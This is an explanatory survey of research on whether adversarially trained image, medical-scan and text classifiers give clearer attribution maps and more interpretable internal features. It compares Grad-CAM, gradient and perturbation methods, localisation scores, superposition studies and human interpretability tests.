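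## For which explanation methods and kinds of data does the benefit appear?

The benefit is clearest for explanation methods that use the input gradient directly, and for photographs and medical scans. Methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE gain little from adversarial training in ordinary image classifiers, and results for text are inconsistent. Robust models may rely more on backgrounds than standard models do, so a clear explanation map can come from a model that uses the wrong evidence.

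### Nine methods on twelve networks

The broadest comparison of methods comes from Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*. They took five designs of convolutional network for ImageNet and compared a standard and a PGD-trained version of each. They also included two networks trained with AdvProp, which mixes unmodified and attacked images. They tested nine attribution methods from three families:

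- **Gradient-based:** the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's effect across many combinations of present and absent pixels.
- **CAM-based:** Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, which uses the weights of the final layer instead of gradients.
- **Perturbation-based:** RISE, LIME and two methods that search for the mask with the greatest effect on the class score.

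The main test used 2,000 images that both the standard and robust versions of a network classified correctly. A second set of 2,000 random images gave similar results. Nourelahi and colleagues kept only images with a single marked object covering at most half the image, because a plain blob already locates about 52% of objects in the full dataset.

Two of the four scores measure how well a map locates the object. In the Pointing Game, a map succeeds if its highest-ranked pixel falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Weakly supervised localisation adds a second box around the bright part of the map, and the map succeeds if the two boxes overlap on more than half of the total area they cover.

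On both scores, robust networks did significantly better than standard ones with gradient-based methods. They did not differ significantly with CAM-based and perturbation-based methods, likely because these methods have less noise to remove. Grad-CAM averages gradients over a coarse grid deep in the network, and RISE and LIME don't use gradients at all.

Adversarial training also didn't make gradients the best way to locate objects. Averaged over the five standard and five PGD-trained networks, Grad-CAM located 62.3% of objects and RISE 56.7%, compared with 47.0% for the plain gradient and 45.0% for Integrated Gradients. Someone who only needs the relevant object's rough location can apply Grad-CAM to a standard network and avoid the large loss of accuracy that adversarial training caused in every design.

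| Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust | Mean confidence, standard | Mean confidence, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55% | 39.83% | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78% | 50.94% | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 56.25% | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.14% | 66.12% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.88% | 50.40% | 0.87 | 0.41 |

The two AdvProp networks avoided this drawback. Both were ResNet-50s with about 77% accuracy, and their localisation scores fell between those of the standard and the PGD-trained ResNet-50. Nourelahi and colleagues list the AdvProp networks' accuracy under attack as 69% and 74%, about twice that of the PGD-trained version. Figures this high may mean that the attack did not work properly on these networks.

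### Why insertion and deletion scores disagree

The other two scores, Deletion and Insertion, track the probability that a network gives to the class. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and measures the area under the probability curve. A small area is better because removing important pixels should make the probability fall quickly. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a large area is better.

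With all three families of methods, robust networks did better on Deletion and standard networks did better on Insertion. This is because robust networks are less confident, even on images they classify correctly.

Suppose a standard and a robust ResNet-50 have equally good maps, and the probability falls linearly to zero as pixels are removed. The standard network starts at 0.89, so the area under its curve is 0.445. The robust one starts at 0.56, so its area is 0.28, which is the better Deletion score because smaller is better. If the probability rises linearly during Insertion, the areas are the same, but the standard network scores better because larger is better. Dividing each curve by the network's confidence in the complete image would remove the difference in this example.

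The measurements fit this account. Across networks, mean confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the mean Deletion score. Insertion and Deletion scores correlated with each other at 0.86, so a map that looked good on one usually looked bad on the other. Neither score had a correlation above 0.18 with the localisation scores. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using Insertion or Deletion to compare models that differ in confidence.

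Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, also found that the two scores contradict each other, in their case when comparing attribution methods on the same network. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM was the only method that did worse than a random ranking on Deletion and the only one that did better than random on Insertion. Differences in confidence can't explain this, because the network was the same for every method. Nielsen and colleagues blame the unnatural images created by replacing pixels.

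Their own test, EvalAttAI, adds a tenth of the attribution map to the image without replacing any pixels, repeats this several times and measures how far accuracy falls compared with adding random noise. They found no general advantage for robust models across six attribution methods and four datasets (CIFAR-10 and three medical ones). But one of their robust models was trained on random noise, and the other was a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. Neither was adversarially trained, so the results don't contradict Nourelahi and colleagues' finding about gradients.

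EvalAttAI would also be a questionable test of adversarial training. Adding a gradient map to an image is much like taking attack steps, so the test favours the plain gradient over other methods almost by design. A PGD-trained model learns to resist such steps, so its accuracy might fall slowly even if its map were correct.

### CLIP and other vision transformers

Nourelahi and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, mainly used a vision transformer. CLIP is trained on pairs of images and captions to turn each image and each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that matching images and texts have similar embeddings. It can then classify an image without further training by choosing the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot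 classification.

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's image encoder, the part that produces image embeddings. Their objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ₎ [ max over δ of ½‖E₍𝓏₎[f(x + z + δ)] − I(x)‖² − h(δ) ]

where f is the encoder with adjustable weights θ, I(x) is the original encoder's embedding of the image x, and z is random Gaussian noise. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that moves the embedding furthest from the original, and training then pulls the embedding back. The term h(δ) equals η‖δ‖²/(2ε) within the l-infinity budget ε and is infinite outside it, where η is a small constant.

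This objective needs neither labels nor captions. It aims to keep an image's embedding steady, and because a caption's embedding has length 1, the image's similarity to any caption can't change by more than the distance the image's embedding moves.

To first order, training penalises the gradient of the similarity, averaged over the noise and weighted by the current error. For a weighted gradient entry u, the penalty is εu²/(2η) if |u| is at most η, and ε(|u| − η/2) otherwise. This is a smoothed version of the l1 penalty that makes gradients sparse, but it shrinks tiny entries less strongly.

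Gong and colleagues also bounded the relative error that this approximation introduces into the best perturbation. The bound is 5/(2μσ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ equals η/ε. Their main settings, σ = η = 1/255 and ε = 4/255, give a bound of about 650,000. This is too loose to be useful, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

They fine-tuned CLIP for two passes through the ImageNet training images, using ten PGD steps per attack. They then measured localisation on 12,419 images with outlined objects. The table also includes linear probing, in which they trained a new linear classifier on the encoder's output, and Grad-ECLIP, an attribution method designed for CLIP.

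| Task | Attribution method | Highest pixel on the object, before and after | Share of the map on the object, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Plain gradient | 25.77%, 71.15% | 31.32%, 53.98% |
| Zero-shot | Grad-CAM | 51.00%, 73.98% | 43.71%, 63.76% |
| Zero-shot | Grad-ECLIP | 86.61%, 87.40% | 60.54%, 62.77% |
| Linear probing | Plain gradient | 27.75%, 65.79% | 32.62%, 51.20% |
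| Linear probing | Grad-CAM | 33.29%, 33.59% | 36.28%, 37.02% |

The plain gradient again improved most, and most of that improvement remained in linear probing. Grad-CAM's large improvement in zero-shot classification differs from Nourelahi and colleagues' result. This may be because Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, worked poorly on the original CLIP and so had more room to improve. But Grad-CAM started even lower in linear probing and hardly improved there. Grad-ECLIP was already good and changed little.

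The effect also carried over, at least partly, to datasets that weren't used in the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's maps did better on Caltech-256 and on a set of bird photographs in the Remove and Retrain test, though this test has the weaknesses of all tests that train new networks. Gong and colleagues also put the fine-tuned encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and its attention maps became cleaner. In one example, LLaVA described a cat that wasn't in the picture, and the map suggested that it had mistaken a black bag for one.

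Classification accuracy transferred less well to other datasets. Fine-tuning a larger version of CLIP with a budget of 4/255 lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 74.90% to 70.88%, but its average zero-shot accuracy on other datasets fell from 72.95% to 60.99%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 62.65% to 18.56%. A model can therefore produce cleaner maps for a new kind of image while becoming much worse at classifying those images.

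Better localisation also doesn't mean that a map matches what people look at. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compared saliency maps with records of human gaze on bird photographs. Without adversarial training, the top 5% of pixels in the two kinds of map overlapped by 33.4%. The overlap didn't clearly change with l2-norm-regularised adversarial training, ranging from 31.8% to 34.2% at various strengths.

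Other evidence on vision transformers is mostly visual. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) plotted attention maps, which show how strongly the network weights each patch of the image, for two transformer designs. In the standard version of one design, the maps from different parts of the last layer were mostly sparse and similar, while in the robust version they highlighted different objects or parts of an object.

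Croce and Hein also placed a small adversarial patch at many positions in an image and recorded the loss at each one. In robust networks, including a convolutional one, the patch did the most damage where it covered features typical of the class, but the loss showed no such pattern in standard networks. This kind of perturbation-based map does seem to improve with adversarial training, though they didn't score the maps.

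### Medical images

Medical scans are a useful test because experts can say where the evidence for a diagnosis should be. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT images of the lung. Six radiologists each rated the gradient maps for 100 images per dataset, from 0 (no correlation with the disease) to 5 (points clearly to the disease).

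Han and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial training that differ in their batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal activations using statistics from a batch of images. One version used the same layers for all images, and the other used separate layers for unmodified and attacked images.

| Images | Standard | Robust, shared layers | Robust, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
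| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement was large except for knee MRI with shared layers, where the maps often highlighted accompanying signs, such as fluid in the joint, instead of the injury. Dataset size doesn't fully explain this exception. The knee dataset was the smallest, with about 3,000 images, but results were much better on the lung dataset, which had only about 6,700.

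Adding random noise to the training images did not have the same effect as adversarial training. One radiologist's ratings of 100 chest X-ray maps averaged 1.14 and 1.35 for networks trained with two levels of noise, and 2.14 for an adversarially trained network.

Separate layers also reduced the loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues found that adversarial training with shared layers clearly reduced diagnostic performance on the two smaller datasets, while performance with separate layers did not differ significantly from that of standard training. But on 22,433 chest X-rays from another institution, even the network with separate layers was slightly worse than the standard one at detecting some conditions, including an enlarged heart.

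On Han and colleagues' scale, 2 means a doubtful, moderate correlation with the disease and 3 means a definite but partial one, so even the best maps were mediocre on average. The radiologists didn't use the maps to make diagnoses. Like the students' ratings collected by Bhusal and colleagues, the results show that people preferred the maps. Han and colleagues call the maps' effect on diagnosis an open question.

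Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, compared maps against the fracture locations that specialists had marked on 69 X-rays. To detect fractures, they trained only a new final layer for each of five robust ImageNet models and a standard ResNet. For each map, they measured coverage, the share of marked points that fell within the highest-ranked pixels. The table shows coverage by the top 15% of pixels, so a random map would score about 15%.

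| Model | Accuracy under PGD | Coverage, plain gradient | Coverage, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 86.96% | 62.72% | 57.36% |
| Swin | 82.21% | 59.08% | 53.34% |
| NIG | 79.45% | 47.99% | 45.74% |
| Revisiting | 78.85% | 60.88% | 52.36% |
| Light | 69.37% | 40.47% | 24.78% |
| Standard ResNet | 0% | 25.84% | 10.59% |

Every robust model had higher coverage than the standard one, whose Integrated Gradients maps did worse than chance. Among the robust models, though, coverage didn't rise steadily with robustness. The models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Robust models are usually less accurate than standard ones on unmodified data, but here they were more accurate on unmodified X-rays (97.6% to 99.2%, against 93.5%), which suggests that other differences between the models mattered.

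The annotations also leave some doubt. Najafi and colleagues describe the annotator as a radiologist in one place and as two orthopaedic surgeons in another, and they don't report how well the two surgeons agreed. A map that traced the outlines of bones might also cover many fractures without showing that the model had recognised them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that receives a different prediction. It shows what would have to change, whereas a saliency map marks places in the existing image. An adversarial example meets this definition, but for a standard model it usually looks like the original photograph with faint noise, so a person learns very little from it.

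Tsipras and colleagues' simple data distribution shows why adversarial training helps. An attack can reverse the standard classifier's prediction by shifting each weak feature by only 0.08, which nobody would notice because those features already vary by about 1 between examples. To reverse the robust classifier's prediction, an attack has to reverse the one strong feature, and that change is easy to see.

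The large-budget attacks described earlier show the same contrast in photographs. The apparent blue-sky shortcut in the horse and zebra experiment is the best example of what these altered images can reveal.

One advantage of counterfactuals over saliency maps is that anyone can check them by running the model on the altered image. But each counterfactual shows only one of many changes that would alter the prediction, and parts of that change may be unnecessary. Neither Tsipras and colleagues nor Santurkar and colleagues tested whether people could predict a classifier's behaviour better after seeing such images.

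### Text and tables

PGD doesn't transfer directly to text, because there is no small step from one word to another. Some methods perturb the vectors that represent words, while others replace whole words or characters. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) replaced words with near-synonyms. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify reviews as positive or negative, and explained the predictions with LIME. They deleted the words LIME ranked highest and measured how much the model's confidence fell on average.

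For BERT, adversarial training raised this score from 7.78 to 10.74 on IMDB film reviews, but only from 33.43 to 34.25 and from 12.78 to 13.18 on two other datasets. For RoBERTa, the scores stayed close to zero on two datasets and close to −1 on the third. When Yoo and Qi used another language model to select the replacement words, BERT scored lower than it did with standard training on two of the three datasets.

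In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) ran a larger test on 32 adversarially trained models, covering BERT and RoBERTa, four datasets and four kinds of attack. They ranked words with Integrated Gradients and masked them in order until the prediction changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of words they had to mask, so it is high when masking a few words changes the prediction.

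They concluded that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity. On unmodified texts, the scores for film reviews and for tweets about climate change barely changed. The scores for two sets of online comments rose for every model, sometimes by a large amount. For RoBERTa on one of these sets, fidelity rose from 5.0% to between 60.3% and 86.9%, depending on the attack used in training.

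Such a rise isn't necessarily good. The models classified comments as toxic or harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. Before adversarial training, RoBERTa kept the same prediction for 86% of the Wikipedia comments, however many words Crothers and colleagues masked. This gave it a low fidelity score for what may have been sensible behaviour. They conclude that masking scores can be used to compare explanations of one text model, but not the interpretability of different models.

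For tabular data, Chalasani and colleagues' results on mushroom and spam data show how sparse the attributions are, but not whether they are correct. Crothers and colleagues cite a 2023 study of gene activity in single cells that tested this more directly and found that adversarial training brought explanations closer to known correct ones.

### Clear maps and reliance on backgrounds

A robust model can still rely on the wrong evidence. A small perturbation can't turn a water background into forest, so the background may be a robust feature even though it isn't part of the object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase reliance on such spurious features, which correlate with the label but don't determine it. They call features that determine the label "core features".

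Their theory concerns linear regression on normally distributed data. If σ² is the model's ordinary squared error and θ its weights, the worst-case squared error is

(1 − c²)σ² + (cσ + ε‖θ‖⋆)², with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Training can therefore slightly increase the model's ordinary error to reduce the dual norm ‖θ‖⋆, and using spurious features can reduce that norm.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal 1, and the model needs a score of 1. It can use the core feature alone, with weights (1, 0), or both features, with weights (0.5, 0.5). Using both reduces the l2 norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71, so an l2 attack does less damage. The l1 norm is 1 either way, so an l-infinity attack does the same damage. If the spurious feature equals 3 instead, weights of (0, 1/3) give the same score and reduce the l1 norm to 0.33. This matches Moayeri and colleagues' finding that l2 training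 encourages models to use spurious features in general, while l-infinity training does so only when those features have a larger scale than the core ones.

They then tested 20 ResNets trained on ImageNet with l2 or l-infinity PGD. One test replaced the background of each image with one from the same class or with a random one. The fall in accuracy from the first set to the second measures reliance on the background. The fall was larger than in the standard networks for nine of the ten l2-trained networks and five of the ten l-infinity-trained ones. For ResNet-50, the relative fall was 9.7% after standard training and 18.9% after l2 training with a budget of 5.

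In another test, they trained a new final layer on each network to tell land birds from water birds. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the type of bird. When the background didn't match, all ten l2-trained networks and six of the ten l-infinity-trained ones lost more accuracy than the corresponding standard network.

ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, gave a similar result. The robust networks lost more accuracy on these images than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. They showed no such extra loss on images with noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so backgrounds may not explain the whole effect.

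Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious feature can improve robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, with the tint correlated with the image's class. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlation.

These results make localisation scores harder to interpret. The Pointing Game is based on the assumption that a network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. If a robust network relies more on the background, a faithful map should highlight the background more and therefore score lower. Nourelahi and colleagues nevertheless found higher scores for robust networks' gradients. Both findings can be true, because a standard network's gradient may be so noisy that its highest pixel often falls outside the object by accident. A higher localisation score can't show that the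 network has stopped using the background, but replacing the background tests this directly.

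## Are the model's internal features easier to interpret too?

Adversarial training makes it much easier to produce recognisable pictures of a network's internal features, but it is less clear that the features themselves become simpler. In a large test, a robust network's units were clearly easier to interpret only when participants saw synthetic pictures of them, not when they saw ordinary photographs.

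### Reconstructing an image from a hidden layer

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns an image x into a list of numbers, its representation R(x). A linear classifier then chooses the class from those numbers. Ideally, two images with similar representations would also look similar. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, showed that this fails for standard networks. As in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment on robust features, they adjusted a source image x₁ to match the representation of a target image x₂, using gradient descent to find the change δ that minimises

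‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

With a standard ResNet-50, the changed image had nearly the same representation as the target but still looked like the source. With a ResNet-50 trained on l2 PGD attacks, the changed image looked like the target, even when the search started from random noise. The match was approximate because a ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 numbers, far fewer than the number of pixel values in the image.

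A single linear feature shows why the results differ. Suppose the feature is R(x) = w · x, and its value is 1 higher for the target image than for the source. To match the target, gradient descent moves the source image a distance of 1/‖w‖ along w. If w = (1, 20), that distance is about 0.05, almost all of it in the second pixel, and the image looks the same. If w = (1, 0), the first pixel has to change by 1, which is easy to see. Adversarial training discourages features like the first because an attacker could exploit their sensitivity to small changes.

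Engstrom and colleagues checked this by limiting the length of δ. The standard network's representation could get close to the target's while the image stayed close to the source, but the robust network's could do so only when the limit was far larger than the training budget. Reconstruction also worked for images from classes absent from the robust network's training data, so its representation evidently contains more than the class label.

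However, reconstruction uses all the numbers at once, so it is weak evidence about any single one. Suppose someone rotated the representation, so that each new number mixed all the old ones, and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. The predictions, the reconstructions and the distances between representations would stay the same, but the individual numbers might no longer mean anything.

### Pictures of single features

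Engstrom and colleagues examined individual features by searching for the change δ to a starting image that makes one number in the representation as large as possible. For standard networks, the resulting images looked much like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. For robust networks, different starting images produced the same recognisable concept, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most strongly. Stopping the search early let them add stripes to a photograph while keeping its original content.

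Earlier researchers needed image priors to get reasonable pictures from standard networks. For example, they randomly shifted and rotated the image during the search, or allowed only images that a separate generator could produce. A prior makes the picture look better, but it can also add content the network doesn't respond to or hide content it does respond to. Robust networks don't need a prior, so their pictures depend only on the network and the starting image.

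The evidence for these pictures is mostly examples. Engstrom and colleagues did not test whether the pictures helped people predict when a feature would be active.

### What adversarial training removes from the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proposed that standard training already finds most of each robust feature, and that adversarial training only removes a small impurity from it. They proved this for simplified data, in which each input is a linear combination of d perpendicular directions, M₁ to M_d, plus noise. Only a few of the coefficients, about k, are nonzero, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients.

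If all the weights in that sum are 1, and constant factors are left out, a typical hidden neuron has these weights after standard training:

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ Mᵢ, where the sum runs over all i ≠ j

The first term is a pure feature. The second, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a little of every other feature. The mixture builds up because the sum of all the directions correlates with the label, so each step of gradient descent adds a little of that sum to every neuron.

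Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 28, with one neuron for each direction. The mixture then gives each of the other directions a weight of 0.0028. An ordinary input contains only 28 of the directions, with coefficients of about 0.19 or −0.19, so the mixture typically contributes about 0.003 to a neuron. Removing it would do little to reduce the loss in standard training.

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.2, spread evenly over all 10,000 directions. Each coefficient changes by 0.002, but these changes add up to 0.056 in each mixed neuron. The 28 active neurons all shift the same way, which moves the output by about 1.6. The output is typically about 0.5 in size on ordinary inputs, so the attack can reverse most predictions. With pure neurons, the same attack would move the output by only about 0.06.

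The theorems cover a network with one hidden layer and ReLU activations. As d grows, standard training gives almost perfect accuracy on unmodified inputs and almost no accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data. Further training on one-step attacks makes the network robust to every l2 perturbation of a similar size. This further training barely changes the weights, since the squared length of the change is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length.

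Allen-Zhu and Li's proof relies on some convenient assumptions. They fix the output weights, raise the neurons' thresholds on a set schedule, and begin adversarial training from a network that has already had standard training. Nobody knows the true dictionary for photographs, if there is one. Still, their CIFAR-10 results look similar to what the proof describes. In a ResNet-34, most neurons' weights kept roughly the same direction during adversarial training, while robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. Pictures of some deep features also changed from a car mixed with other patterns to a clean car.

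In this account, the network keeps its features and loses only the impurity in each one, rather than dropping whole non-robust features as the other account proposes. If real networks also lose this impurity, their individual neurons should become easier to interpret.

### Superposition

A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things because the network has more features than neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks trained on artificial data. The networks had to compress a list of features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct the list. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than the layer had dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. One network stored five features in two dimensions by arranging their directions as a pentagon.

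The drawback is interference, meaning that an active feature makes the features it overlaps with look slightly active too. This rarely matters when few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features together. If a layer packs 100 features evenly into 50 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.1. Changing one feature by 0.01 changes its own reconstruction by 0.01, before any threshold is applied. Changing the other 99 by 0.01 as well, each in the harmful direction, brings the total change in that reconstruction to about 0.11.

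In the toy models, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition took attacks 80% as long as the input. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks.

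### Interventions in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability each affect the other, using toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. They first changed the amount of superposition by varying how often the features were active. More superposition generally made the models more vulnerable, except for a dip when the models arranged features in opposite pairs.

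This intervention also changes the inputs, so superposition may not be the only cause of the difference. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result, because an attack has less to exploit when fewer features are active.

Next, they trained new models on a mixture of unmodified and attacked inputs. At a given level of feature activity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In a pair they examined closely, the average interference in the standard model was twice that in the robust one. But the robust models were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the total amount doesn't fully explain their robustness.

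Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy model to find out which features adversarial training removes. One experiment had 30 strong features, with a maximum value of 6, and 70 weak ones, with a maximum value of 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The standard model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

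The setup makes this outcome likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest possible value of a weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error. The result shows that adversarial training can remove whole features, but not that it does so when features differ less in strength. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the features have similar strength, which may be why their network keeps them.

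### Sparse autoencoders in real networks

Researchers can't directly set or measure the amount of superposition in a real network because they don't know the network's true features. They estimate it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope each direction corresponds to one feature.

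Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet classifiers that had l2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and wrote that they could think of no other explanation.

Alternatively, a robust network may ignore much of the fine detail in an image, so its activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations to a common mean and variance, but this doesn't remove a difference in how many ways they vary. It is also unclear which network they used, because they call it a ResNet-18 but give the layer sizes of a ResNet-50.

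They also found that PGD increased the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack increased it only to 128. One would expect this if strong attacks exploit interference. But if the autoencoder learned only from unmodified images, it might need more directions to describe any unusual activations.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They calculated the share pᵢ of an autoencoder's total activation that belongs to each direction i, and defined the number of effective features as

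F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active directions count as four effective features, so F, the number of effective features, is 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

They then trained networks of various sizes with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On two-class tasks, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, by up to about 100%. On ten-class tasks, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

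Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features to a network with spare capacity but removes features from one with little. This might reconcile their results with Gorton and Lewis's, since ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10. But the two teams used different measures, and no experiment has compared those measures on the same networks. The number of effective features depends on the autoencoder's settings, so it is useful for comparing networks but not as a literal count.

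The results also make it harder to attribute the clearer pictures from robust networks to reduced superposition. If reduced superposition were the only reason, a robust network with more effective features than its standard counterpart should be harder to interpret. Neither team tested this, because neither asked people to interpret the features.

### Tests of single units with people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could interpret units in nine models, including a robust ResNet-50. They randomly chose 84 units from each model, where a unit is usually one channel of a convolutional layer. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. Guessing would be correct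 50% of the time. At least 63 people completed the test for each model.

In one version of the test, the example images were photographs from ImageNet. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. In the other version, the examples were synthetic images made by maximising or minimising the unit's activation. Participants did significantly better with the robust ResNet-50 than with the standard one, and better than with any other model except GoogLeNet, a much older network. But even for the robust model, photographs helped participants far more than synthetic images did.

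The synthetic version supports Engstrom and colleagues' claim that robust networks give clearer pictures of their features. The robust network had little or no advantage in the version with photographs, which is a better test of whether the units themselves are easier to understand because it doesn't depend on how well a picture can be synthesised. The simplest explanation is that adversarial training improves the pictures more than it simplifies the units.

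The test might have missed a real difference, though. Participants compared only photographs that produced extreme activations, and a unit that responds most strongly to one clear concept can also respond moderately to several others. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs for two other networks, including the standard ResNet-50, participants did much worse. They didn't run this harder version on the robust network, although it would be the most likely to show a reduction in mixed responses.

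## How much adversarial training is needed, and can other training give the same maps?

Clear gradient maps need much less adversarial training than a good defence does. Networks trained with very small perturbation budgets already have them and lose little accuracy. Penalising the gradient or training on random noise can give similar maps without PGD, though few studies compare these methods under equal conditions. Training networks to have recognisable gradients also makes them more robust.

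### Small budgets

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, then attacked the networks with ten-step PGD.

| Training budget | Accuracy on unmodified images | Under PGD, 4/255 | Under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
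| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Even a network trained with a budget of 1/255 had gradients that followed the object in the image, and very large attacks on it often produced features of another class. Yet it was as accurate as the standard network and had almost no robustness at the usual budget of 8/255. This fits Lunk and colleagues' finding that small budgets already make gradients sparser.

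The evidence for clearer gradients is visual. The true loss in accuracy may be larger than the table shows, because the standard network was not very accurate for its design. In *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues reached 95.00% accuracy with a standard network of the same design.

Aggarwal and colleagues also used the box-overlap test described earlier (weakly supervised localisation) to measure how well heatmaps locate the birds in CUB, a set of photographs of 200 species. They list budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 but don't give the norm.

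| Training budget | Box correct, given the true class | Class and box both correct | Class correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 60.37% | 50.0% | 81.12% |
| 0.5 | 77.93% | 61.03% | 78.69% |
| 1 | 74.55% | 55.89% | 75.88% |
| 2 | 69.93% | 50.10% | 70.02% |

The smallest budget gave the best boxes and lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. A method designed for this task did slightly better, getting both the class and the box right 62.29% of the time.

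Gong, Dou and Farnia found a similar peak on Imagenette in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. With an l-infinity budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the Gini index of the gradient, which measures sparsity, rose from 0.47 to 0.57. The average DiffROAR score, which measures how informative the gradient's ranking of pixels is, rose from 1.81 to 2.95 points, and accuracy rose slightly, from 89.04% to 90.46%. With a budget of 0.10, the gradient was sparser still, with a Gini index of 0.66, but DiffROAR fell back to 1.97 and accuracy to 78.85%.

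Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that DiffROAR kept rising with the budget, so the best budget evidently depends on the network and the data. One would expect a peak from the three regimes that Srinivas and colleagues described.

### What a practitioner gives up

Accuracy can fall much further than in these small-budget examples. In Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, PGD training lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 20 points. Kim and colleagues also found that the networks with better maps were less accurate.

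Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy more when training images are scarce. STL, a ten-class dataset of 96-by-96-pixel photographs, has only 5,000 labelled training images. Ganz and colleagues found that l-infinity adversarial training lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on it from 82.60% to 54.90%.

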